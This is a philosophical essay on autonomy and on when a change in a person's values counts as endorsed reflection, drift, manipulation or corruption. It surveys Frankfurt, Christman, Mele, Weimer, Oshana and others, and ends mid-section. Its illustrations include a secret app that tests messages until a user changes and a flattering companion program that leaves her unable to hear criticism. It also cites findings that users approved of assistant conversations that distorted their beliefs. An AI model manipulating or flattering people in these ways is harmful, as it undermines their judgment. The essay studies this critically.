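# Telling endorsed reflection from drift, manipulation and corruption of values

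## What it means to want one's values to change only in certain ways

People's values change. Children give up their first ambitions, converts take up new faiths, new parents find they care less about their careers, and societies come to condemn practices they once thought normal. Philosophers who write about autonomy, or governing oneself by one's own motives, have long asked which of these changes a person can call her own and which merely happened to her.

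The question is now also practical, because people take their moral and personal problems to AI systems. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, sets out two demands: AI systems should not change people's values illegitimately, and they should not hold back legitimate changes. Keeping everyone's values as they are would meet the first demand but not the second, so anyone who accepts both needs a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

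### Values, preferences and meta-preferences

A value lasts longer and applies more widely than a preference, which can be as slight as wanting tea this morning. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, reserves the word "value" for deeper principles that carry over from one situation to the next and consistently shape how a person judges them. Honesty is a value in this sense, and wanting a frank opinion about a haircut is a preference that may express it.

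A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences or values. A smoker who wishes that she did not crave cigarettes has one. Meta-preferences about the future usually come with conditions. *Conditional meta-preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes someone who would want to stop believing in a cause if putting it into practice led to disaster. The conditions need not be admirable. Another person in the post would want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but to drop it once most of her friends had turned against it.

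A growth meta-preference is a wish for one's values to change for the better. People who have this wish seldom accept every means of fulfilling it, with good reason. Someone who wants to become a better person does not yet know in detail what that better person will care about, because if she did, she would probably care about it already. So she cannot specify the new values in advance, but she can say which influences she trusts, perhaps argument, experience, or the example of people she admires. These influences generally work better when the new value has some merit, whereas a lie works about as well for a bad value as for a good one.

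*Endorsed reflection* is a change of values through a process that the person accepts, or would accept if they viewed it fairly. For example, a man might spend a year reading about farming, argue with his brother the butcher, and end up caring about animals. *Drift* is a gradual change that nobody intended and that the person did not weigh. A lawyer might join a firm meaning to do legal aid and ten years later care mostly about her standing among the partners, without being able to name the month when that changed.

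*Manipulation* is influence that changes someone by a method that fails to respect their judgment. Philosophers disagree about exactly what makes influence manipulative, but a standard example is a sect that cuts a recruit off from her friends and then offers her its own warmth. *Corruption* is a change that damages a person's ability to judge values. For example, years of heavy drinking can change what a man cares about and also weaken his ability to notice the change. The two can overlap, since the sect's methods may well also damage the recruit's ability to judge values.

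### Four ways to become generous

Suppose that a woman called Maya wants to become more generous. She might get there by any of four routes:

- She reads arguments about what people owe to strangers, volunteers at a food bank, has second thoughts, and comes out of them giving more.
- She moves to another city for work, and picks up her new colleagues' habit of giving without noticing that she has done so.
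- She installs an app that secretly varies its messages to her, keeps the wordings that work, and carries on until she gives more.
- She talks every evening to a companion program. Its steady flattery makes her more generous, and also leaves her unable to hear criticism.

By assumption, Maya ends up equally generous in each case. She gives the same amounts, cares about giving just as much, and tells a friend who asks that she is glad she changed. Before she changed, she also wanted to become generous.

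Most people will still feel that the cases differ. The food bank looks like endorsed reflection, the move like drift, the app like manipulation and the companion like corruption. Small changes to the stories would alter these verdicts. If Maya had chosen the city because its people were generous, hoping to become more generous herself, she would have accepted the process in advance, and calling it drift would seem wrong. If the app had told her exactly what it was doing and she had switched it on anyway, much of the complaint against it would no longer apply. The verdict therefore depends at least partly on Maya's attitude to the process, not just on the mechanism.

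### Why approval afterwards cannot be the test

The simplest test, asking Maya after the change is complete whether she approves, cannot distinguish the four cases because she approves in all of them. So either the cases do not really differ or approval is the wrong test.

Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) gives an independent reason to blame the test. It examines the common habit of choosing whatever one expects to be glad of later. This often works. Harman knows she will be glad tomorrow if she writes her paper tonight instead of going to a film, so she should write. But suppose a drug would warp her perceptions, so that she made terrible and harmful choices while feeling happy about them and glad she had taken it. She can confidently predict that she would be glad, but this gives her no reason to take the drug.

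The gladness in the drug case is arguably unreasonable, so Harman turns to cases where gladness is perfectly reasonable. Even there, expecting to be glad of a choice can be a bad reason to make it. A fourteen-year-old who has a child now will love that child and be glad that she did not wait. If she waits, she can expect to be glad of that too. If she reasoned from expected gladness about both options, she would conclude both that she should have the child now and that she should not, so the reasoning must fail for at least one of them.

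Another of Harman's examples is closer to Maya's situation. A person who rather likes her own laziness and her habit of challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves. She foresees that the army will make her tough and respectful, and will also make her value those traits. Harman argues that her future gladness is not a good reason to enlist. The process that changes her character also makes her approve of the change. An app that worked just as gradually could have made Maya thrifty and proud of her savings, and she would then have been glad of that.

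Harman also states a principle that might seem to lie behind the reasoning. Roughly, if I reasonably expect that I will later reasonably prefer something, and that I will be in no worse a position to know the facts or to evaluate them, then I should prefer it now. The second condition matters here because months of flattery leave Maya in a worse position to evaluate her own conduct, so her approval counts for little. After the app, she may still judge as well as she ever did. In that case, if the app wronged her, a test for damaged judgment will not detect it.

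Some evidence from real conversations supports this, though it mostly concerns beliefs. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users approved more often than average of conversations with a marked potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Approval was also above average when the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when a user had made a value judgment or taken an action that was untrue to her own values. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the researchers often identified the latter cases by the user's expressions of regret. They would probably have missed a user whose values had shifted and who was content with the result.

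Regret, then, is some evidence that a change went wrong, while contentment is much weaker evidence that it went right.

Simply consulting the earlier Maya instead does not help. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, discusses whether people facing a choice that will change their values, such as becoming a parent, should decide by their current values, their later values, or something else. In Maya's case, both her earlier and later values favour the result, since she wanted to be generous and is glad that she now is. If her earlier self would object to anything, it would be to how she became generous.

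### The regress of endorsement

Perhaps the notion of approval used so far is too casual, and a deeper kind would work better. Much of the modern debate began with this idea. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act. His 1971 paper, as quoted in Pomona College lecture notes, gives the example of an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but does not want this craving to make him take it. He can therefore truly say that a force other than his own moves him to take it.

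The view explains what is wrong with unwanted cravings. It helps less with Maya's case, because she wants her generosity to move her in all four cases. It also leads to a regress. Suppose Maya's generosity is her own because she approves of it. The app might have produced that approval too, so we have to ask whether the approval is her own. If it is her own because she approves of it in turn, the same question arises about that further approval, and so on.

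The series of approvals can go three ways. It can continue forever, in which case nothing is ever certified. It can stop at an approval that nothing certifies, but then it is hard to see why it could not have stopped at the generosity itself. Or it can rest on something other than an approval. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes a further worry about where such a series begins, the *ab initio* problem. If a person's self-government ultimately depends on something she cannot reflectively endorse, it seems to start from something she does not govern.

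A related objection doesn't depend on an infinite series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that oppression or manipulation can taint a person's judgments about herself as easily as her ordinary desires, so judging those desires from a higher level does not free her from such influence.

Frankfurt tried to stop the regress without being arbitrary. He first appealed to a "decisive commitment", which he later explained as one that a person makes without reservation, seeing no reason to keep deliberating. Later still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction with one's motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, grants that both replies stop the regress but argues that neither gives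 sufficient grounds for personhood. Deciding to ask no more questions does not explain why the last approval has any special relation to oneself.

The test of satisfaction seems to rank Maya's two cases the wrong way round. In the companion program case, flattery has left her with no reservations, so she easily passes. In the case where she volunteered, she still has second thoughts on some evenings, so she may fail.

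Replacing the hierarchy of approvals with a test of coherence doesn't help much either. Laura Ekstrom proposed that a preference is truly a person's own when it coheres with the rest of her character. But Maya wanted to be generous from the start, so generosity fits her character however she acquired it.

The remaining option is to ground the series in something other than approval. John Christman and Alfred Mele, for instance, appeal to how the person acquired the value. Other candidates include her social circumstances, the quality of her reasons, and her earlier wishes about how she should change.

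### Competence and authenticity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the many conditions philosophers have proposed for autonomy into two families. Competence conditions concern a person's capacity for rational thought and self-control, and her freedom from debilitating illness and systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values she acts on are in some sense her own, which theorists often explain in terms of her capacity to reflect on and endorse them.

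The companion program damages Maya's competence, because someone who cannot hear criticism has lost one of the main ways of finding out that she is wrong. The app does not damage her competence, and any complaint she has against it is about authenticity.

The move to the new city is harder to classify. Maya can think as well as before, and nobody set out to change her, but she never considered the habit she picked up. Disqualifying the value for that reason alone would be too strict, because everybody takes most of their values from family and surroundings. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* concludes from this that a person need not be the ultimate source of her values so long as she can assess them critically. By that standard, Maya's new habit may well be acceptable if she could examine it when a visiting friend pointed it out.

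How strictly to judge a change in values depends partly on the purpose of the judgment. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, and any sensible account has to grant it to most adults. Ideal autonomy is an aspiration that few people may ever reach. Someone who picks up a habit without noticing can still have basic autonomy, though she falls short of the ideal. A person who wants to grow usually hopes for more than basic autonomy, so she can regret having drifted without thinking that she had stopped running her own life.

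Critical assessment can also involve emotion. Critics of accounts that stress rational appraisal point out that people's values often rest on care, commitment and their ties to others. Maya may learn more from one conversation with a hungry man at the food bank than from all her reading, and the pity she feels is as much a part of her reflection as the arguments are.

### Procedural and substantive tests

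A second division, independent of the first, is between procedural and substantive tests. Under a procedural test, whether a value is a person's own depends only on how she formed it or how she holds it, so any value is her own if it has come through the right kind of scrutiny. Under a substantive test, it also depends on what the value is, or on the person's standing and options.

Maya becomes generous by all four routes, so her case does not show how procedural and substantive tests differ. Suppose instead that the reading, the volunteering and the second thoughts had led her to conclude that her own needs count for nothing and that she should obey whoever asks. A defender of a purely procedural test has to accept this value as hers if the reflection was sound, while a defender of a substantive test can refuse. Some hold that nobody can autonomously choose to be a slave. Susan Wolf requires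 an ability to tell right from wrong, and Paul Benson's milder version requires only that the person regard herself as worthy to act.

Both tests have drawbacks. The procedural test allows for unusual ways of living, but it can also count self-contempt as a person's own when they have never known anything else. The substantive test is supposed to judge whether a life is the person's own, but the judge's idea of a good life can influence the verdict. If the standard is high enough, hardly anyone meets it, and those who fail may include the oppressed people the theory was meant to help.

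### If no moral facts stand above our attitudes

Some philosophers believe there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. They could in principle also assess Maya by finding out whether generosity is as good as she now believes. If it is, she has improved, even if the way she changed was questionable. They would still care how she changed for practical reasons, since people can learn moral facts only through their own judgment, and a person whose judgment is damaged will tend to miss them.

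The question is more pressing for those who think that no moral facts exist independently of our attitudes. They cannot simply check whether the new values are true. They have to judge the new Maya by somebody's attitudes, and her old attitudes, her new ones and her neighbours' may all disagree. If the change had made her thrifty and proud of it, she would have been right by her own standards, just as she is now.

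Such a philosopher can say that values only change and never improve, but most people who want to grow would find that hard to accept about their own lives. Otherwise he has to find the difference between growth and mere change in the attitudes themselves, or in how one set of them gives way to another. A common suggestion is that a person's values improve as they approach what she would value after ideal reflection with full information. But ending in conviction is not enough to make a process ideal, because the companion program ends in conviction too. The philosopher still has to say which ways of changing one's mind count as reflection, which was the original question about Maya.

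## The view that a value's history decides whether it is one's own

Philosophers agree that brainwashing undermines autonomy, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* notes, they do not agree on why. Defenders of historical theories think the reason is that whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how she acquired it. This would stop the regress of endorsement, because a value's origin is not another endorsement that would itself need endorsing.

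### Ann and Beth

The main argument for historical theories uses pairs of people whose minds are alike in every relevant way. Weimer calls them psychological twins in *Beyond History* (2009). The best-known pair comes from Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*.

Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has worked out over many years. She likes her life and thinks long days in the office would ruin it. Their dean wants Beth to produce more. When ordinary persuasion fails, he secretly has psychologists find out what drives Ann, and they conclude that it is her peculiar ranking of values. Brainwashers then instil the same ranking in Beth overnight and erase any values that compete with it. Beth wakes up loving her work. When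 she reflects critically on her new way of life, she endorses it as fully as Ann endorses hers.

Most people judge that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that Beth's is not, at least on the first morning. Ann's and Beth's present minds do not differ in this respect, so Weimer argues that any difference in whether the devotion is their own must lie in their histories.

One way to resist is to look for an ability that Beth must have lost. David Shoemaker suggested that victims of mind control cannot examine and alter what the controller put there. Weimer replies that a controller need not remove this ability, because he can instead place the new values at the centre of the victim's identity. She then uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom questions them. This happens to Beth. Many people also hold the values they grew up with in this way, so holding values like this is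 not a reliable sign of brainwashing.

### Christman's three conditions

John Christman set out a detailed historical account in 1991. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its conditions. In slightly plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
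2. her lack of resistance was not, or would not have been, due to factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Beth fails the first condition, since she would have fought the dean's scheme if she had known of it. Ann presumably had no objection to the way she came to love philosophy. The hypothetical half of the condition is needed because hardly anyone watches her own values form. A woman who has never thought about how she came to love music can still pass if she would not have minded. The second condition deals with people who fail to resist because of something like drunkenness or hypnosis, and the third with people who fail to resist because they are lying to themselves about what is happening.

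Mele objected that Christman's conditions concern only the past. Even the demand for rationality applies only to reflection on how the desire developed. (Christman told him in a letter that he wanted to require some present rationality too.) Mele's counterexample, which Weimer recounts, is an addiction researcher called Alice. After careful thought, she makes herself a heroin addict to study addiction from the inside. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had believed and decides it would be best to get rid of the desire, but she can't. The desire's history meets Christman's conditions, yet she does not govern herself with respect to it.

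So a person can develop a desire autonomously and then stop possessing it autonomously. Mele's first remedy was to require that she be able to shed the desire if she rationally judged that she should. Weimer thinks this is too weak. He imagines another addicted researcher, whose great willpower and access to good clinics would let her quit if she decided to. But she is as stuck as Alice, because she can think of nothing except the next dose and so will never decide to quit.

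Requiring that people be able to drop any value at will would be too strong, however. Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could do no other, and a devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children, yet nobody would conclude that these values are not their own. Weimer instead requires that a person be able to respond when something important changes. Suppose that on the night before his speech Luther had seen reliable evidence that a translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on. If he could not take in the evidence, or could not change his values in response, his firmness would begin to look like a lack of autonomy. The historical Luther seems to have been open to such a change, since he reportedly said that he would retract his views if Scripture or clear reason convinced him.

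Weimer keeps a historical requirement and adds this one. The added requirement still matters for growth, because it concerns something a person can do about a value long after she has forgotten where she got it.

### From resistance to alienation

Christman later changed his account, and *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes the 2009 version in full. That version still requires competence, meaning that the person must be able to act effectively on the value and reflect on it critically. Authenticity now depends on how she would respond if she reflected on the value at length, in various conditions, and with an adequate description of how she acquired it. The value is her own if she would not then be alienated from it, provided that nothing distorts her reflection. By alienation, Christman means feeling and judging that the value has no place in an acceptable story of one's life.

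This sets a lower bar than wholehearted approval, which Christman thinks few people can manage. It also shifts attention from how the person came to hold the value to the value itself. Maya might be furious to learn that the app had secretly experimented on her, and still see no reason to become less generous. Under the 1991 conditions, her fury is evidence that the generosity is not her own, because it suggests she would have resisted if she had known. Under the 2009 conditions, it matters only if it turns her against generosity itself.

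The later version has more trouble with Ann and Beth. If Beth learned the whole story, she would judge it by the values the dean gave her, and she might well call it both an outrage and the best thing that ever happened to her. For this reason, Weimer suspects that only a directly historical account can handle psychological twins. Quante raises a similar problem. Whoever imagines the reflection has to choose a standard for it. If the standard is the person's actual psychology, she may feel no alienation where she ought to. If it is a general idea of what people reasonably want, her own biography no longer counts, although it was the point of the theory.

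Quante also finds the notion of alienation unstable. If only deep alienation disqualifies a value, the kind that leaves a person unable to present any settled sense of herself, the test is too easy to pass. If milder alienation disqualifies it too, the test is about as demanding as the one it replaced. A person who examines her bad temper and condemns it is also using the capacity that makes people autonomous, so it would be odd to count her verdict as evidence that she lacks autonomy.

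Quante proposes treating people as autonomous by default instead of looking for a complete list of conditions for autonomy. Anyone who doubts a person's autonomy in a particular case would have to give sufficient reasons. He argues that nobody can be certain of having listed every way autonomy can fail, and that overly demanding theories encourage paternalism.

The proposal resembles the presumption of innocence and has a similar appeal. But it mostly settles who has to make the case, and leaves open which facts about a value's history would be good enough reasons for doubt. It also works badly for hidden influence, since Maya cannot complain about experiments she never discovers.

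### Values that bypass the person

On Mele's account, as Weimer sets it out, a value is compelled, and so not the person's own, if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and, as a result, she is now practically unable to shed it. These capacities include assessing and revising her values rationally and identifying with values after informed reflection. She is practically unable to shed a value if her own psychology prevents her from creating the conditions in which she could lose it and those conditions will not arise on their own.

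The dean's brainwashers bypassed Beth completely, offering her no reasons and leaving her nothing to decide. Parents arguably bypass small children too, since children learn to share long before they can assess sharing. But most children grow up able to revise what they learned, so the second half of the condition keeps it from disqualifying nearly everything people learn early in life.

The bypassing condition has two exceptions. A person is not compelled if she arranges the bypassing herself, perhaps by paying a hypnotist to make her enjoy exercise. She is also not compelled if she has, or once had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with the new value, unless unwanted bypassing produced those attitudes too and she cannot shed them. The second exception covers many people who want to grow. Maya wanted to be generous before the app first messaged her, so by this standard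 the app did not compel her to be generous, however badly it treated her. Mele presents compulsion as one way a value can fail to be a person's own, and he could add others. But the bypassing condition alone does not explain what was wrong with the app.

In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) defends a similar condition on when people are responsible for what they do. Someone is not responsible for an action if three things are true. First, for years his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and he was responsible for having those values. Second, recent manipulation to which he did not consent changed those values suddenly and radically. Third, the new values leave him either unable to act otherwise or able to do so only because of values that the manipulators supplied. Mele's example is an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind. Manipulators give her the values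 of a ruthless killer overnight, and few people want to blame her when she acts on them in the morning.

Intuitions are much weaker about another of his characters, Phil, a nice man who often spends his weekends building houses for charity and has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Brain surgery changes this belief overnight. On Saturday he builds as usual, and for the first time he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most readers would deny him that credit. If so, our sense that history matters may depend heavily on whether the manipulation turned the person against who he used to be. Maya resembles Phil more than Beth in this respect, because every route takes her where she already wanted to go.

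### People with no past

If values need a history to be one's own, it is unclear what to say about someone who has no history. Philosophers call such beings instant agents. Mele imagines one, Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the power to shed any of them. Nobody has manipulated her, and she has no earlier self to override, so it seems arbitrary to deny that her values are hers.

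Athena may be impossible if Donald Davidson was right that a creature without the right causal past would have no thoughts. Mele therefore adds the case of "minutelings". These are human bodies that technicians grow unconscious for years, give a copy of a real person's psychology, and then wake for a single minute. He takes no position on whether a minuteling would be responsible for a decision it made in that minute.

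These odd cases affect what a historical theory should require. Under a positive requirement, a person must have a certain kind of past, such as one in which she helped form her values. Athena automatically fails this requirement. Under a negative requirement, a person need not have helped form her values, but she must not have undergone certain kinds of interference. Athena passes this one. Mele adopts only a negative requirement, because it explains the verdict on the kind woman without committing him to a view about Athena.

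Ordinary children raise much the same problem. If an adult is responsible for some of what she does, there was a first time she was slightly responsible for an action, and she acted then on values she had not chosen. Michael McKenna concludes that for such a child it makes no difference how she got her first values. In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021), he combines a non-historical theory for toddlers with a historical requirement for developed adults.

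Mele disagrees even about the toddlers. In his example, Mickey is a nice little boy who has not yet done anything for which he is responsible. Manipulators give him a rascal's values in his sleep, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him. Mele points out that Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour, so he had at least a little control over what he valued. The new values were also very different from his old ones, and he would hardly have acted as he did without the manipulators. This suggests that manipulators can override the values of someone who has barely begun to form his own character.

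Taylor Cyr has used the same comparison against historical theories in general, arguing that manipulated adults and young children both owe their values to luck. *Moral responsibility and manipulation* (2020) defends Mele's version, replying that the argument fails against it. Mickey's case suggests a possible reason. A child who starts out with unkind values is unlucky, but nobody has replaced the values he had before.

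### The reply that only the present matters

Frankfurt accepted the conclusion that his critics found absurd. If someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire and it fits the rest of his psychology, then as far as responsibility goes, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele). On this view, Beth is as responsible for her new working habits as Ann is for her old ones.

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues for a similar conclusion using another of Mele's stories, in which manipulators turn a woman, also called Beth, into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert thinks moral blame would be appropriate if she then maliciously injured someone, because blame is a reaction to ill will and her ill will is real. How she weighs another person's safety against her own desires shows her attitude towards that person, even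 if she had no part in becoming someone who weighs things that way.

McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, argues more cautiously that defenders of the historical view have not yet refuted their opponents. His own example of an instant agent is Suzie Instant, who comes into existence with an ordinary woman's psychology. If Suzie is responsible for her first action, one may wonder why Beth is not responsible for what she does on her first morning with her new values. A defender of the historical view can answer that Beth, unlike Suzie, already existed and had values of her own, which the dean destroyed.

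Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, tries to reach the same verdict as the historical view without appealing to history. His character Larry goes on stage with a hypnotist, hoping to lose his fear of clowns. The hypnotist instead makes him want to rob a bank and want to act on that desire. Matheson agrees that the desire is not Larry's own, but because it does not fit with the rest of his mind. Even an ideal narrator who knew everything in Larry's present mind could not tell an intelligible story about why he robbed the bank. Unlike earlier coherence accounts, this one does not require consistency, so a man who is torn about giving to charity can be responsible both when he gives and when he does not.

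The idea works well for an isolated desire but is less convincing when the manipulation is thorough, because each new value fits better the more of a person's mind the manipulators replace. On this view, the hypnotist could make the robbery more Larry's own by changing more of Larry's mind. The idea also handles Maya's case no better than Ekstrom's coherence test does, since her giving makes sense in all four cases.

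Much of this dispute is about blame because it grew out of the debate on free will. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, so they have to explain whether and how manipulation differs from other causes. But whether someone deserves blame and whether her values are her own are separate questions. The victim of Manson's duplicate may be right to resent her even if Beth's old friends are also right that she is not really Beth. The friends' concern is closer to that of people who want to grow, who want to know which changes would develop the person they are and which would replace that person. Talbert's argument could succeed entirely without answering this.

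### Indoctrination that works through reflection

Real indoctrinators often encourage a great deal of thought, whereas imagined cases of overnight brainwashing leave no room for it. Pérez de Calleja's *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019) draws on research by Dounia Bouzar to discuss young people whom the jihadist group ISIS recruited. These converts reasoned about their new views and endorsed them on reflection. Pérez de Calleja argues that they still were not self-governed in adopting even the first of these views, and that none of the main accounts of autonomy explains why. She leaves aside whether they are to blame for what they went on to do.

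Mele's account has difficulty with this case because the recruiters did not obviously bypass the converts' capacity to assess values. The converts used that capacity to reach the conclusions the recruiters wanted. Christman's first condition has the same difficulty if a convert watches her own conversion and welcomes it.

Pérez de Calleja's explanation is that emotional needs come to limit the possible results of a person's reasoning. She suggests that autonomy sets requirements for a person's emotional state and emotional dependencies, though she only tentatively sketches what they are. She does not require detachment from other people or from one's own doctrines.

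Christman could reply that emotional dependency is one of the factors that inhibit self-reflection, so his second condition already covers these converts. That seems fair, but the condition then needs a way to tell harmful dependency from ordinary attachment, which also affects what people can bring themselves to believe. Maya became generous partly because she pitied a hungry man. The relevant difference may be that pity gave her more to think about, whereas a recruit who would lose all her friends by doubting has a strong motive to stop thinking.

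Metz (2025), in *Unlearning Agency*, describes a different kind of damage, using the example of the American cult Heaven's Gate. In the mid-1990s several of its men had themselves castrated to leave their human desires behind. They were so eager that they flipped a coin to decide who would go first. A psychiatrist examined one member who wanted the operation, found no psychosis, and judged the wish authentic and long-standing. By most tests that look only at a person's present desires, these men were doing what they wanted.

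Metz thinks the cult taught its members to stop seeing themselves as people who make decisions. They got new names, most ending in "ody", and wore the same gender-neutral clothes. A notebook specified how large to make pancakes and how to cut them. Partners supervised every phone call. Metz calls this a reverse agential education, because children gradually learn that their choices are their own and that they must answer for them, and the members learned the opposite. In the end they doubted that they were competent to choose and no longer wanted preferences that set them apart from the group.

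The process was slow, and people could resist it. Many members left, and the group gave some of them money to get home. This makes the case more realistic than Beth's, but those who stayed may have been the most willing to conform from the start, so it is hard to say how much of the final result was due to the training.

The case shows a weakness in asking whether someone resisted. A former cult member quoted by Metz remembers thinking of the brainwashing as a purge and says, "I welcomed the brainwashing". Mele's 2025 condition does not apply either, since it requires a sudden transformation. Weimer's requirement handles the case better, because a person who thinks she is not qualified to question her leader cannot review her values when evidence against them mounts.

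Metz thinks the fault lies in how members acquired their beliefs, so a group could do this kind of harm even if it taught only truths. His account would not cover every corrupting influence, though. Maya's companion program flatters her, so she probably thinks too well of her own judgment. If she began asking its permission before every gift, her case would look more like those Metz describes.

### Maya's routes, and why drift is the hard case

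The accounts give different verdicts on Maya's generosity:

| Test | Food bank | New city | Secret app | Companion program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christman 1991: no resistance to the process | Hers | Hers if she would not have minded copying her colleagues | Not hers if she would have resisted the secret testing | Not hers, because flattery inhibits self-reflection |
| Christman 2009: no alienation from the value | Hers | Probably hers | Probably hers, even if she resents the app | Not hers, because her reflection is distorted |
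| Bypassing that she cannot undo | Not compelled | Not compelled | Not compelled, since she already wanted to be generous | Not compelled, for the same reason |
| Weimer's ability to review | Passes | Passes if she can reconsider the habit | Passes if she can reconsider | Fails |
| Quante's presumption | Hers | Hers until someone gives a reason for doubt | Open to challenge once she finds out | Open to challenge |
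| Frankfurt: present endorsement | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |

The accounts agree about the food bank case. The companion case fails any test that requires Maya's judgment to be working, and this has more to do with her present state than with how she got there. The accounts disagree about the app case. The 1991 conditions come closest to the common view that the app wronged her, because they take into account what she would have thought of the process.

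Drift is a harder case for these theories because most of their examples involve one person doing something to another. When Maya picks up her colleagues' habit, there is no scheme for her to discover, and her values don't change in a single night. Her judgment plays no more part in the change than it did with the app. Disqualifying a value for that reason alone would be too strict. If the person must also be unable to shed the value, most values acquired through drift still count as her own.

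Maya's case is fairly easy, since she wanted to be generous anyway. The lawyer who drifted away from legal aid is a better test. Christman's question of whether she would have resisted seems to be the right one, but the answer depends on when one asks it. On her first day, she would have been appalled by a description of herself ten years later. But the change in any one month was slight, and by then she had already absorbed the earlier changes. She would have resisted the whole process but perhaps no single step of it. Nobody at the law firm planned those steps, but another former cult member quoted by Metz describes the same pattern in a cult, where somebody did: "They ask you to betray yourself so gradually that you never notice".

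Christman's conditions do not specify when in a long process we should imagine the person assessing it. If the lawyer assesses it now, she judges her history by the partners' values. If she assesses it from her first day, she judges as a young woman who has never met a client, and she might also object to changes that came simply from learning the job.

Ishtiyaque Haji's view of conditioned children suggests a way to avoid choosing between these two moments. As Pérez de Calleja reports it, conditioning that instils a new habit of deliberation does not undermine autonomy if the children can still notice the habit, reflect on it critically and counter its influence. Pérez de Calleja is not convinced, because the children still did not acquire their priorities by assessing them. But the suggestion has some force for drift, and it fits well with Weimer's requirement. Suppose an old classmate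 shows the lawyer a letter the lawyer once wrote explaining why she wanted to practise law. If she can take the letter seriously, and could change course if it persuaded her, she has some control over what she values now, even though she had very little over how she came to value it.

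## The view that social conditions decide

Suppose the old letter persuades the lawyer, and she wants to go back to legal aid. Whether she can depends on her debts, who else would hire her, and what the partners would do if she asked for fewer paying clients. Relational theories say that such facts can bear on whether she governs herself, even though they are not about her mind or how she came by her values.

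These theories assume that everyone's values come largely from other people, and they distinguish relationships that help people govern themselves from those that get in the way. Feminist philosophers developed most of these theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains, they disliked the traditional picture of an autonomous person as a self-made man who needs nobody, but they still wanted to explain what oppression does to people who come to accept it.

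### Causes of autonomy and parts of autonomy

The causal claim is that relationships foster or stunt the development of autonomy. A child learns to notice what she wants and to trust her own judgment partly because adults take her seriously. Hardly anyone denies this, and defenders of historical theories, such as Christman, can accept it.

The constitutive claim is more controversial. It holds that certain social relations are part of what autonomy is, so a person who lacks them is not autonomous, however well her mind works. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Marina Oshana. Two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological processes, but one could leave and the other's society gives her no way out. The two are equally autonomous if social relations matter only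 as causes, but the woman who could leave is more autonomous if those relations are part of autonomy. These women differ only in their surroundings, unlike Mele's Ann and Beth, who had similar minds but different pasts.

Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, argues that the causal claim draws attention to outside forces, such as punishment or a lack of schooling, and away from the shared ideas through which people interpret themselves. Her example is a student who acted in violent, misogynistic pornography and told an interviewer that it made her feel like a strong, independent woman. Nobody obviously forced her, and she was pursuing independence itself. Martin thinks the student's culture gave her a poor set of ways to express that wish. This is plausible, but it may not require the constitutive claim, since misleading ideas can also cause people to misunderstand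 what they want.

### Control over one's own life

Oshana's own account is strongly constitutive. She thinks an autonomous person must have actual power over the important matters in her life. Her best-known case is a woman living under the Taliban who chooses a life of total dependence out of religious piety. The woman is not allowed to earn her own living, has no legal custody of her children, and can travel only with a male relative and with permission. She would be punished swiftly and harshly for any show of independence. Oshana denies that the woman is autonomous, even if she endorses every part of this life.

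The reason does not depend on what the woman wants. Oshana makes the same point about Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves cities for his career, and counts her own interests as less important than his. Oshana says that she lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient", whereas many philosophers look for a fault in her preferences. In Oshana's view, a newly released prisoner who would rather be back in prison is autonomous, provided that he can think competently, because nobody now controls him.

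Oshana is judging global autonomy, the autonomy of a person's life as a whole. Local autonomy concerns particular choices or desires, and someone with little global autonomy might still have local autonomy over some of these. Whether a particular value is a person's own is closer to a local question, so Oshana's verdict on a woman's life does not settle which of the woman's values are her own.

Other accounts emphasise the options people have. Joseph Raz imagines a woman alone on a desert island with a wild animal that hunts her. She makes plenty of choices, but they are all about staying alive. Natalie Stoljar's earlier work concerns whether people can recognise that oppressive norms are mistaken, but in a 2014 paper that Khader discusses, she requires that people be able to break such norms without loss. This standard is so demanding that a woman fails to meet it if she would miss promotion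 by no longer wearing make-up, even if her employer has no dress code.

### Standing to answer for oneself

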